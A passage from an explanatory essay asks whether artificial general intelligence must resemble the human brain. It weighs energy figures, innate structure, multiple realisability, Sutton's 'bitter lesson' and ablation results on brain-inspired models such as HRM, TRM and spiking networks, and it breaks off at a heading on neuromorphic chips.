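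In a September 2026 interview, *中国科学院院士张旭：类脑智能有望5年内走进千家万户* (冀, 2026), Zhang Xu, who heads the Chinese Neuroscience Society, said that the brain runs 86 billion neurons on 20 watts, while an AI system of the same scale draws 8 megawatts, 400,000 times as much. Zhang gave no source and did not define "scale", and there is no standard way to count a language model's neurons. Darwin Monkey, a Chinese neuromorphic computer, allows a rough check. According to Sify, it simulates over 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses on about 2,000 watts. Scaling it up to 86 billion neurons gives 86 kilowatts, about a hundredth of Zhang's figure, while scaling it up to the human brain's very roughly 100 trillion synapses gives 2 megawatts, a quarter of his figure. Neither estimate is a good guide to the power use of ordinary AI, because Darwin Monkey uses the sort of chip that Zhang recommends. His 8 megawatts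 is close to the power draw of Sequoia, a supercomputer on which IBM simulated a network of brain-like size in 2012. If his figure comes from there, which is only a guess, it measures the power needed to imitate neurons rather than to do what a brain does.

It is fairer to compare the energy used for similar work. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, so training a frontier model on 50 gigawatt-hours takes as much energy as running about 14,000 brains for that long. But every person has to learn separately, whereas a developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as the hardware allows. If 100 million people use the model, its training takes 500 watt-hours per user, about what a brain uses in 25 hours. *Brain-inspired computing* (Mohamed, 2026) gives 2.9 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query, which is probably dated and too high for a short text answer. Even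 that much energy would run a brain for only about nine minutes, and many people would need longer to write a good answer. Agents that work for hours use much more, so the machine doesn't always use less energy than a person would.

None of the main definitions of AGI limits how much electricity a system may use. High consumption would prevent AGI only if nobody could afford or supply the power. Byrnes has estimated that a computer could be about 10,000 times less efficient than a brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. A brain uses about 20 watts, so such a computer would use 200 kilowatts, which costs 20 dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Hardware would add to the cost, and a shortage of power could slow progress. The brain's efficiency is therefore a strong reason to want brain-like chips, especially in robots, but it is only weak evidence that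 the first AGI will run on them.

### Innate structure

Animals start life with some abilities. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. In his 2019 paper *A Critique of Pure Learning*, Anthony Zador argued that most of what animals do well comes from evolution, which has to pass it on through what he called a genomic bottleneck.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries 2 bits, which makes about 6 billion bits in total. A brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need about 3.7 million billion bits, some 600,000 times what the genome holds. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain. Zador thinks this is an advantage, because rules short enough to fit are likely to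 capture something general about the world. Most artificial networks begin training with random weights. In 2026 Zador and colleagues proposed starting them from a compact developmental program, so that they have useful assumptions built in before training.

Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues made a related argument about the mind in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). Infants expect solid objects not to pass through one another (intuitive physics) and expect people to act on goals (intuitive psychology). Lake and colleagues argued that these expectations let people learn quickly by building causal models of what they see. Their example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DeepMind's program practised each Atari game it learned for about 924 hours, compared with about two hours for a human player, and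 still scored less than a tenth as well as the human on Frostbite. Someone who understands the game can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the program would have to retrain.

Both arguments conclude that AGI will need built-in knowledge like ours, but they concern different levels of resemblance. Zador wants AGI to use the compact rules that wire a brain. Lake and colleagues wanted it to have human concepts, but did not insist that these be innate. They were also wary of using neuroscience to decide which models of the mind were plausible.

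The obvious reply is that a machine can acquire such knowledge by training. Hassabis points out in his conversation with Manyika that DeepMind's video model Veo 3 learned some intuitive physics, including how liquids flow and how shadows fall, by training on a few billion videos. This is far more than a baby sees. But training resembles evolution as much as childhood, in that a network has random weights only at the start of its first training run, and every later copy can start with what it learned.

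The bottleneck also leaves open how much the brain knows at birth. A short genome could easily specify one circuit to be repeated, as Hawkins's theory requires, and leave the copies to learn nearly everything. Byrnes likewise thinks the cortex is mostly a learning machine and that the detailed inheritance is elsewhere in the brain. So a developer who accepted all of this evidence would still have to choose between building in a lot of knowledge and building in very little. Every learner needs some bias towards certain patterns to generalise, but that doesn't mean it needs the brain's bias.

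### Mechanisms that current systems lack

The remaining, more specific argument is that the brain has some mechanism that today's AI lacks, that AGI needs what that mechanism does, and that AGI therefore needs the mechanism. Subutai Ahmad, Numenta's chief executive, makes a broad version of this argument in *Today's cutting-edge artificial intelligence is based on neuroscience* (2023). He writes that AI rests on findings from the 1950s and 1960s and has yet to apply the breakthroughs of the past 30 years.

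Continual learning is the usual example. A doctor improves with each patient, but a deployed language model's weights normally stay fixed until its developer trains a new version. Zador and colleagues (2026) credit the brain's ability to keep learning to its pairing of a fast-learning hippocampus with a slow-learning cortex. They add that chemical signals besides dopamine adjust the process, with noradrenaline signaling novelty and acetylcholine affecting when synapses change. They acknowledge that developers now give models searchable documents and contexts of millions of tokens, but say these "simulate memory without implementing learning".

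Hassabis agrees about the gap. In Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*, he says that AI should "continually learn online from experience" and that today's systems don't yet match human intelligence. He told CMSWire that learning is almost a defining feature of AGI and that DeepMind was working very hard on the problem. But he can agree that AGI needs continual learning without holding that it must learn the way the brain does. The same 2026 paper by Zador and colleagues recommends robots that pool their experience across a fleet, so that each learns from the others. Brains can't pool experience this way, but fleets of self-driving cars already do.

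A system of drives is the other main candidate. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, Byrnes divides the brain into large-scale learning algorithms, for example in the cortex, and specific evolved reflexes, for example in the hypothalamus. The algorithms learn how the world works, while the reflexes make some results, such as food, pain and company, matter to the animal. Zador and colleagues suggest in 2026 that robots may need such internal goals to explore without exhaustive training data. They add that a language model will apologise for a mistake but, unlike an embarrassed speaker, has no emotional reaction to learn from.

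An AGI probably needs something to make it prefer some outcomes to others. Engineers have long supplied this by writing a reward function, a rule that scores results, and a chess program can pursue checkmate without anything like hunger. It is unclear whether a few simple rewards would be enough for an agent that has to set its own projects over months. If they aren't, the brain's many drives would be a sensible place to look for more. That would support the route claim, but establishing necessity would require showing that no other arrangement could do the job. Such demonstrations are rare even for abilities much simpler than motivation.

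### Programmes in China and the United States

Brain-inspired computing is one of the main parts of the China Brain Project, a national programme that began in 2021. According to the Zhang interview, investment and financing in the field have passed 3 billion yuan. The interview also says that Shanghai's Yangpu district has issued measures to promote the industry and that Zhang's society has organised a technical roadmap. Zhang began a Shanghai research programme combining brain science and AI in 2014, and expects brain-inspired personal computers to reach ordinary homes within five years.

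His reasons have little to do with whether AGI must resemble the brain. He objects to AI's dependence on graphics processors and huge data sets, and wants small organisations to be able to train private models on their own machines. He also says that brain-inspired systems are explainable and avoid the hallucinations of large models, but offers no test results. Darwin Monkey's builders at Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab copy the brain at a lower level than Byrnes would. They reproduce the working state of neurons and the signals between them, but leave out the finer processes inside each cell. 汪's article compares this stage to a child drawing an outline before filling in the face.

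In the United States, the largest recent bet is by a start-up, Flourish. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports that it raised 500 million dollars to map real neurons and their connections and find the brain's "core algorithm". At seven yuan to the dollar, that is more than the whole Chinese total. The plan is close to Hawkins's programme, but Flourish's pitch is about low power use, with a target of 20 to 50 watts. By June 2026 it had not shown a working system that matched its ambitions, and there may be no single core algorithm to find. Los Alamos and other Department of Energy laboratories are also trying to develop AI that runs on 20 watts, according to Dickman.

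These efforts may take too long to produce the first AGI. Zador and colleagues think a coarse working model of a mouse's brain is feasible within five years, a primate's within ten and a human's within twenty. Hassabis thinks AGI could arrive in four years or less. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) links this to his growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical path. If he is roughly right, the first AGI will come before anyone has a working model of a primate's brain, and its developers will only be able to borrow things from neuroscience that are much easier to copy, such as a learning rule or a way of storing memories.

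## What are the reasons to think it need not?

A developer who expects to reach AGI before anyone can model a primate's brain is assuming that most of the brain's design is optional. The Transmitter's January 2025 essay *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* defends that assumption by comparing AI with computer science, which took some early inspiration from the nervous system and then developed without it. The essay predicts that AI will do the same. That would count against the route claim, but the necessity claim is harder to refute because it is false only if an AGI could lack the resemblance in question. Nobody has yet built a system that everyone accepts as an AGI, so the arguments against the necessity claim are indirect.

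### Multiple realisability

In the 1950s some philosophers argued that sensations are brain processes in the same way that water is H2O. Hilary Putnam replied in his 1967 paper *The Nature of Mental States* that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism". Philosophers define a functional state by its causes and effects. Injury causes pain, and pain leads to crying out, nursing the wound and wanting relief. On this view, anything inside an organism that plays this role is pain, whatever it is made of. Similarly, a device that catches mice is a mousetrap, whether it uses a spring or glue.

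Putnam's main evidence came from animals. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their nervous systems are so different that they are unlikely to share a single physical and chemical state whenever they feel it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument in two premises: at least some kinds of mental state can occur in physically different forms, and a kind that can do so is not identical to any one physical kind. So some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one kind of brain state. In a passage quoted in *Putnam on identity theory*, Putnam adds that one psychological state shared by a mammal and an octopus, but physically different in each, would be enough to refute the opposing theory, because that theory covers every psychological state.

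General intelligence is plausibly a functional state, since most definitions of AGI refer only to what a system can do. But something that could have several mechanisms in principle may have only one in practice. A computer made of water pipes could run any program, given enough pipes and time, but nobody will ever run a language model on one. Engineers need actual examples of different mechanisms that do the same job, and animals provide fewer than one might expect. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests memory as an example, because people remember with the hippocampus and bees with the mushroom bodies, a very different structure. Yet the philosopher John Bickle points out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of molecular signals to turn short-term memories into lasting ones.

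In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) doubted most of the animal examples because neuroscientists use other species to learn about human brains, which would work poorly if each species' brain did the same job differently. Korbinian Brodmann, whose 1909 map of the cortex is still a standard reference, studied 55 species of mammal and gave matching areas the same number in each. In the 1980s, researchers inferred from brain damage in monkeys that one visual pathway identifies objects and another locates them, and they expected the same of people.

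Bechtel and Mundale suspected that philosophers were describing minds in broad terms and brains in fine detail. If we call a person and an octopus simply "hungry", we should describe their brains just as broadly, and may then find that they match. Their brains differ when described in more detail, but so does their hunger, because the two animals look for different food in different ways.

They limited their conclusion to "organic life forms". Even among these, mammals have similar brains partly because they inherited them from a common ancestor. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to their argument, holds that inherited similarities are the wrong evidence and that the useful cases are similar traits that evolved separately. An AI system shares no ancestor with people, so we can infer little about it from what mammals have in common.

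The point about coarse and fine description applies much better to AI. If a lawyer and a language model can both draft a contract, they have the same ability in a coarse description but not in a finer one, because only the lawyer keeps learning on the job. A definition of AGI that requires only typical adult performance on a list of tasks uses the coarse description and leaves room for very different mechanisms. There is less room if the definition also requires a human ability to learn and adapt.

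Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a function can severely limit which mechanisms could perform it. Brain cells do much more than send electrical pulses. For example, nitric oxide affects their activity, and cells called astrocytes help to regulate synapses. Anything that reproduced all of this at the right speed might have to be made of much the same material as the brain. Simulating it would not be easy either, because simulating the interaction of two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computing.

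This is a good argument against expecting a human mind to be easy to duplicate, but an AGI needn't be a duplicate. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about achieving very specific abilities by other means. She also distinguishes the answer to a problem, which can appear in any medium, from the process of finding it, and most definitions of AGI concern the answer.

Lawrence Shapiro's objection to Putnam matters more for the indicator claim. Shapiro argues that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not really two ways of removing a cork, because the metal makes no difference to the job. When devices do differ in how they work, he argues, they have so little in common that any law covering them all is "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice. If he is right, the more an AI's mechanism differs from the brain's, the less one can predict about it from human psychology.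 A person who can do research mathematics can almost certainly learn the routines of a new office, but an AI might be able to do the mathematics without being able to learn the routines.

### Aeroplanes and birds

The popular version of Putnam's argument is that aeroplanes fly despite bearing little resemblance to birds, a comparison made in Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model* (2020). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is more cautious in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He calls language models "ghosts", a kind of statistical distillation of what people have written, and thinks they may be to animals as planes are to birds. He also thinks further training might make them more like animals.

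Aeroplanes and birds actually have a good deal in common. Both stay up by moving a wing through the air so that it pushes air downwards, and one equation gives the lift for either:

L = ½ρv²SC

Here ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the area of the wings and C is a number that depends mainly on their shape and angle. A 9-kilogram albatross with 0.6 square metres of wing, gliding at 16 metres a second near sea level, needs a C of about 1 to support its weight. A 320-tonne jumbo jet with 525 square metres of wing, cruising at 250 metres a second in the thin air 11 kilometres up, needs about 0.5. Both also have to balance and steer, but they differ in their materials and in how they push themselves forward.

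In Marr's terms, aeroplanes and birds share a problem and some of the principles for solving it, but not the physical mechanism. So the comparison counts against the claim that AGI needs spiking cells, but not against Blake Richards's claim that any intelligent system must follow certain general principles, since aeroplanes and birds obey the same aerodynamics.

The comparison also makes building AGI look easier than it is. People can define flight without mentioning birds, so an aeroplane only had to fly. No aircraft can do everything a crow can, such as perching on a twig, finding its own food and raising its young. People define AGI by the whole range of human cognitive abilities, so building it is more like building an artificial crow, and might require copying more of the brain.

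### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who worked out temporal-difference learning while studying how animals learn, argues from the history of AI instead. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concludes from 70 years of research that general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge "by a large margin".

Sutton explains this by the falling price of computing. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding their own knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Suppose this knowledge makes a program perform as if it had ten times the computing power. If the power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, a program without the knowledge catches up in about five years. The first program gets the faster hardware too, but Sutton thinks built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it harder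 to scale.

The machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers gave up programming computers to look for edges, as Marr and Hildreth had done, and trained networks that learn what to look for. The clearest example is the board game Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo started from human games, while its successor, AlphaZero, learned only by playing against itself and became the stronger player.

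Sutton objects to "building in how we think we think", though many people would take this as a broader warning against copying the brain. His examples of what to leave out include simple ideas about space, objects and other agents, so his objection applies to anyone who would write the intuitive physics and psychology of Lake and colleagues into a program by hand. But he wants engineers to build in methods that can discover such things, and a learning rule taken from the brain is such a method. Byrnes's plan to copy the cortex's learning algorithm would therefore be consistent with Sutton's view as long as the copy kept improving with more computing.

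Zador's proposal to start networks from compact, genome-like wiring rules is harder to classify, because such rules amount to prior knowledge, but evolution found them through a very long search, a method Sutton approves of. Karpathy likewise calls training on internet text "our crappy evolution", a practical substitute for the evolved abilities that let a newborn zebra run after its mother within a few dozen minutes.

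Even Sutton's example from vision borrows something from biology. He notes that modern networks retain convolution, which entered AI through Fukushima's imitation of the visual cortex. The essay is therefore good evidence against hand-coded knowledge but very little evidence against brain-inspired learning rules. Sutton also generalises from examples he picked. He described the essay's lesson in Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, as an observation about one period of history that needn't hold for the next 70 years.

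### Sutton's criticism of language models

Developers of language models often cite the essay in support of making them larger, but Sutton disagrees. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the models mimic people, learning what a person said in a given situation, whereas an animal acts and learns from what happens next. He argued that without a goal the models have no standard for telling a right response from a wrong one, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens.

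Patel replied that predicting the next word is a goal, and that developers had already used reinforcement learning to bring such models to Olympiad gold-medal standard in mathematics. Sutton answered that predicting words doesn't change the world, and that mathematics is different because one can compute the consequences of a step, whereas in the physical world one has to learn them.

By 2026 Sutton was describing language models as a positive example of the bitter lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computing, and a negative one, because they depend on human writing, which will run out. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he considers them a "dead end" for superintelligence, although he told the audience that people would have to wait and see whether something else replaced them.

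Sutton's alternative is a design called OaK, for "options and knowledge". The agent sets itself small problems, as a baby does when it tries to make a toy repeat a sound. For each problem it learns a way of behaving, called an option, and what that option leads to, so it can plan with options instead of single movements. Sutton acknowledged in the lecture that he had no large-scale example, mainly because networks still tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new.

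In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about their company, Sutton calls this forgetting "totally curable". He would give each weight its own learning speed, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. He would also keep adding units with fresh random weights, because a network trained with ordinary backpropagation gradually loses the variety it started with. Zador and colleagues look to the interaction between the hippocampus and the cortex for continual learning, whereas Sutton and Javed hope to get it by modifying backpropagation. If Sutton and Javed succeed on a large scale, advocates of brain-like AI will lose their usual example of a mechanism they say AGI must copy.

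Sutton still thinks animals matter a great deal. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he told Sequoia that animal learning is a source of inspiration "but not constraint". In Marr's terms, he thinks AGI has to solve the problem that animals solve, learning throughout life from the results of their actions, but can use a different algorithm and hardware. Karpathy doubts that squirrels or AlphaZero show that a machine could learn this way from scratch, because squirrels inherit a great deal from evolution and Go is a simple, closed world.

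### Different constraints

Some features of the brain may be solutions to problems that computers don't have. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and most of the brain's growth comes after birth. The instructions for building the brain have to fit into a genome, and the animal has to find enough food to run it. A data centre can be as large as its owner can afford and power, and engineers can copy a trained network's weights exactly.

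Neurons are also slow. People can recognise a picture in about half a second. If each neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to respond to its inputs, at most about 100 steps can follow one another in that time, so the brain has to do a great deal in parallel. A processor running at 1.5 billion cycles a second completes 750 million cycles in the same half second, so it can run much longer chains of steps. Long connections also use a lot of a brain's resources. Cao notes that the layout of the visual areas seems to result partly from keeping the wiring short, so an engineer who copied that layout might only be copying a way to use less nerve fibre.

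The transformer ignores several of the brain's limits. A brain must process speech as it arrives, but a transformer can take in a whole text at once, with each word tagged by position. Its attention step multiplies one set of changing activity by another, which would be hard for neurons to do. According to The Transmitter's essay, transformers also have no working memory and no sense of time, and ChatGPT cannot wait ten seconds before answering a question unless it runs a program. But a transformer makes up for the missing working memory by rereading a text that grows with every word it writes. For both memory and timing, the network lacks the brain's mechanism and the larger system supplies the function in another way, which is a small-scale example of multiple realisability.

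Because engineers can copy a trained model, a company can spread the cost of training over millions of users. It can therefore also afford to give the model far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 80 years without sleeping would get through about 10 billion words, a thousandth of the 10 trillion in a large training set. Learning from little data, which is essential for an animal with one short life, is therefore useful to such a company but not necessary.

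However, brains and computers share some constraints. Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Any agent therefore has to use rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Faster chips also don't make a seedling grow or a customer reply any sooner. If general intelligence is largely a response to limits like these, an AGI may need some of the brain's solutions.

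### What AI has done without further copying

More direct evidence comes from what AI can already do. Language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and by 2026 they were solving open problems, as even Zador and colleagues grant. The programmer Willison wrote in October 2025 that coding agents that were really good at using tools in a loop already existed. Patel told Sutton that when many different programs would meet the specification, such agents were also getting better at choosing designs that developers like.

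Deep learning has also solved scientific problems that had stumped people for decades, as Quanta Magazine notes. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The second version, whose design DeepMind published in 2021, uses attention to compare a protein with related ones from other species, and a further step helps keep its estimates of the distances between amino acids geometrically consistent. Its designers built in expert knowledge from biology and geometry, not from neuroscience.

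Companies disclose much less about their leading language models. In Karpathy's outline of the usual method, developers train a network on internet text, then on examples that people have selected, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks that engineers have tuned. The artificial neuron and reinforcement learning are the only parts of this outline with old connections to the study of brains and animals. Undisclosed methods might also draw on neuroscience, although a company that had found a decisive technique by studying the hippocampus would have little reason to hide its source.

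These achievements refute some narrower claims about what AI needs. Sutton says nobody anticipated how skilfully neural networks would use language, which had long seemed to require symbolic methods. Mathematics and programming have turned out not to need a body or a childhood. Each refuted claim should make people less confident that AI needs some other feature of the brain, but only somewhat, because the abilities that are easiest to achieve without such features are likely to come first, and the remaining ones may still need them.

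Defenders of the necessity claim can accept all of this, because great skill in many fields is not yet generality. A system that proves theorems but isn't an AGI doesn't contradict their claim. Patel himself observed that all mammals keep learning throughout their lives and AI systems don't, while AI can do mathematics that almost no animal can. One would expect such uneven abilities if AI still lacked some essential mechanism, but also if engineers had started with text and mathematics because the data were plentiful and the answers easy to check.

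A better test would use a system whose designers had not copied the disputed feature of the brain, such as its pairing of fast and slow memory. After the system's training had ended, people outside the company would choose a few hundred jobs for it. It would have to learn each employer's ways over several months without losing its earlier skills, and do nearly all the jobs as well as a typical skilled adult, including manual jobs if the definition of AGI covers them. Researchers would also need to look inside the system for the feature, because training might have produced it unintentionally. If the system succeeded and they didn't find the feature, the claim that AGI needs it would be false. If the system failed, the claim would still be unproven, because a different design might succeed without the feature.

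## Do systems modelled on the brain perform better?

The route claim is easier to test than the necessity claim, because several teams have already copied some feature of the brain and published their results. A good score alone is weak evidence that the copying helped, since a new system usually differs in several ways from the systems it is compared with. An ablation, which removes only the brain-inspired part and measures how much worse the system gets, is more informative.

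### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company, published a network called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that it solved 40.3 percent of a public set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's test. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5 percent and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 21.2 percent. HRM had only 27 million weights and had trained on about 1,000 puzzles, without first learning any language.

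HRM's design is based on the observation that different parts of the cortex work at different speeds. Activity changes slowly in areas that handle abstract information and quickly in areas close to the senses, and feedback connections let the slow areas guide the fast ones. HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast module for detailed work. Both are small transformers, and each repeatedly updates its own state, which is a block of numbers.

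The fast module first revises its state twice, using the puzzle, its own previous state and the slow module's state, which stays fixed during these updates. The slow module then revises its state once, using the fast module's result. This cycle runs twice, and then the program reads an answer from the slow state. Ordinary looping networks tend to settle early, so further repetitions change very little. In HRM, each slow update gives the fast module a new problem to work on, so its state keeps changing for longer.

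The program can run these six updates up to 16 times in an outer loop, feeding both states back in between rounds to improve its answer. A learned score determines when it stops. During training, the program checks its answer after every round and adjusts the weights. Each module has four layers, so a full run amounts to 4 × 6 × 16 = 384 layers of processing.

Sapient's researchers also looked for a resemblance to the brain inside the trained model. They used the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the activity along one direction. Activity that varies equally in three directions and not at all in any other has a ratio of 3. After training on Sudoku, the slow module had a ratio of about 90 and the fast one about 30, a threefold difference. The difference between high and low areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25-fold. An untrained copy of HRM had no such difference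 between its modules. The researchers acknowledged that the evidence was correlational, so the resemblance might have nothing to do with the model's score.

### Removing the hierarchy

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, examined HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On puzzles the foundation keeps hidden, HRM scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considered the first score impressive for such a small model but did not consider the second real progress.

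The foundation's researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of Sapient's training program. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. The hierarchy may not explain even that gap, because HRM does more computation with the same number of weights.

The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using more passes during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both answered in one pass. Sapient had reported more than doubling the score of an ordinary transformer, but its model added both the hierarchy and the mechanism for repeating and halting.

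ARC Prize also found that HRM uses a puzzle's worked examples only during training, when it learns which transformation goes with the puzzle's identifier. When solving the puzzle, it receives just a grid and that identifier, so it can't attempt a puzzle that its developers left out of training. Most of the score came from learning individual puzzles in this way. When the researchers trained HRM only on the examples from the 400 puzzles in the test, and dropped 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31 percent. A person can work out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle on the spot, which is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence.

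### The same scores without the biology

Four months after HRM appeared, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the biological rationale, saying that it obscured which parts of the model helped. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses the slow state to hold the current answer and the fast state for rough working, and a single two-layer network updates both. With 7 million weights, TRM scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40 and 5 percent for HRM. It also solved 87.4 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus, while HRM solved 55 percent. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the paper won the 2025 first prize for papers.

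In the Sudoku experiments, Jolicoeur-Martineau tested two features that Sapient had justified by comparison with the brain. Giving TRM separate networks for the fast and slow states reduced its accuracy to 82.4 percent. Sapient had also traced errors back through only the last update of each module, partly because a brain is unlikely to store a full record of its past activity. Doing the same in TRM reduced accuracy to 56.5 percent.

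TRM still had two states and a loop. Mithil Vakde, who publishes as mvakde, used neither in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (2026). Vakde trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, and it scored 44 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The design choices that most affected the score were how the network represented each cell's position and whether it had a learned code for each puzzle. Either changing the position representation or removing the codes cut the ARC-AGI-1 score to 24 percent.

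Vakde also objects to calling TRM a 7-million-weight model, because it trains over 100 million more weights to store its puzzle codes. Part of TRM's score comes from a procedure unrelated to recursion. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that having the model vote over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle adds 10.75 points to the accuracy of its first answer. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026), a combination of standard vision networks that treated the grids as pictures reached 60.4 percent after training only on ARC puzzles. A single vision transformer scored 54.5 percent.

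Sapient's account of the brain explains where HRM's designers got their idea, but only the ablations revealed that it was a poor guide to why the model scored well. HRM counts a little in favour of the route claim, because thinking about the cortex led to a design that other researchers found worth improving. But on these puzzles they improved it by making it less like the cortex, and large language models have since overtaken HRM and the models derived from it.

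### Fast and slow states after HRM

Later experiments suggest that having several speeds is useful after all. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, keep a single state in which every number follows the network's output at its own fixed rate, a:

new state = (1 − a) × old state + a × output

A number with a rate of 1 copies the latest output, while one with a rate of 1/49 still keeps about 54 percent of its old value after 30 updates. The program reads its answer only from the slower half of these numbers. This version scored 50.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 91.2 percent on the hard Sudokus. When every number had the same rate of 1/7, the Sudoku score was 81.9 percent, so varying the rates added about nine points.

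Glass and colleagues think the slow half helps because it stops the network from memorising the training puzzles. Their explanation doesn't involve planning or the cortex, and engineers had been building recurrent networks with several speeds for years. The case for separate modules is weaker. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) compared separate fast and slow modules with one shared module, keeping the number of weights the same. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while the separate ones did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting a simple cellular automaton.

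Sapient has better evidence for its design from language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a billion weights for about 1,500 dollars and measured each change at equal training compute. An ordinary transformer scored 40.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Training it to predict only the answers, and not the questions, raised this to 47.7 percent. Letting it read each question in both directions raised the score to 53.2 percent, and switching to HRM's brain-inspired fast and slow modules raised it to 60.7. The modules therefore supplied just over a third of the total gain. Repeated computation alone doesn't explain their benefit, since HRM scored 82.2 percent on a reading test where a plain looped transformer scored 76.2.

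The model came close to some larger open models that had trained on at least 100 times as much text. The comparison makes it look somewhat more efficient than it is, because larger models wrote some of its training examples and the $1,500 figure excludes their cost. Sapient also hasn't yet shown that the advantage holds above a billion weights, which is small for a language model. Still, this is the strongest result so far for a brain-inspired architecture in this family, and it comes from a comparison that Sapient's first paper didn't include.

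### Spiking networks

Spiking networks copy the brain at a lower level, by imitating the signals that pass between cells. An ordinary artificial neuron outputs a number every time the network runs, whereas a spiking neuron builds up a voltage and sends a spike only when the voltage reaches a threshold. In the usual simplified model, some of the voltage leaks away at each time step, new input adds to the rest, and the voltage returns to zero after a spike.

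Suppose half the voltage leaks away at each step, the threshold is 1 and the input is a steady 0.6. The voltage goes from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, so the neuron fires on every third step. With an input of 0.4 it never fires, because the voltage can't rise above 0.8.

Spikes save energy because a neuron that receives one only adds the connection's weight to its voltage, whereas a neuron in an ordinary network first multiplies the weight by its input. By a common estimate, based on chips with 45-nanometre features, an addition uses 0.9 picojoules and a multiplication plus an addition uses 4.6. If a spiking network runs for four steps and its neurons fire on a fifth of them, each connection carries 0.8 spikes on average and uses 0.72 picojoules, less than a sixth as much as in an ordinary network.

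Spiking networks usually copy only the brain's signals, not how it learns. A spike is all or nothing, which gives backpropagation no slope to follow, so developers commonly substitute a smooth curve when they calculate the corrections. Brains probably can't use backpropagation in this form.

Spiking networks have become more accurate at recognising images. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) reports that Spikformer, an early spiking transformer, reached 74.81 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories of photograph, and that newer designs have passed 80 percent. *SAFformer* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.44 percent with 27 million weights and 5.88 millijoules of energy. ConvNeXt-T, an ordinary convolutional network of about the same size, reached slightly more, 82.1 percent, in 2022.

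*Vision SmolMamba* (2026) puts the energy use of one spiking model at 2.0 millijoules, compared with 15.1 and 23.4 for two ordinary models, which were 2.0 and 3.5 percentage points more accurate. The accuracy gap is wider in language. According to *Closing the Theory-Practice Gap in Spiking Transformers via Effective Dimension* (2026), a spiking version of the language model BERT judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly 87.8 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for BERT itself, so the spiking version made about 60 percent more mistakes.

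Larger spiking language models exist, but they don't show that spikes are a good way to learn language. SpikingBrain, a Chinese project from 2025, converted an existing open model, so much of its language ability came from ordinary training.

### Neuromorphic chips

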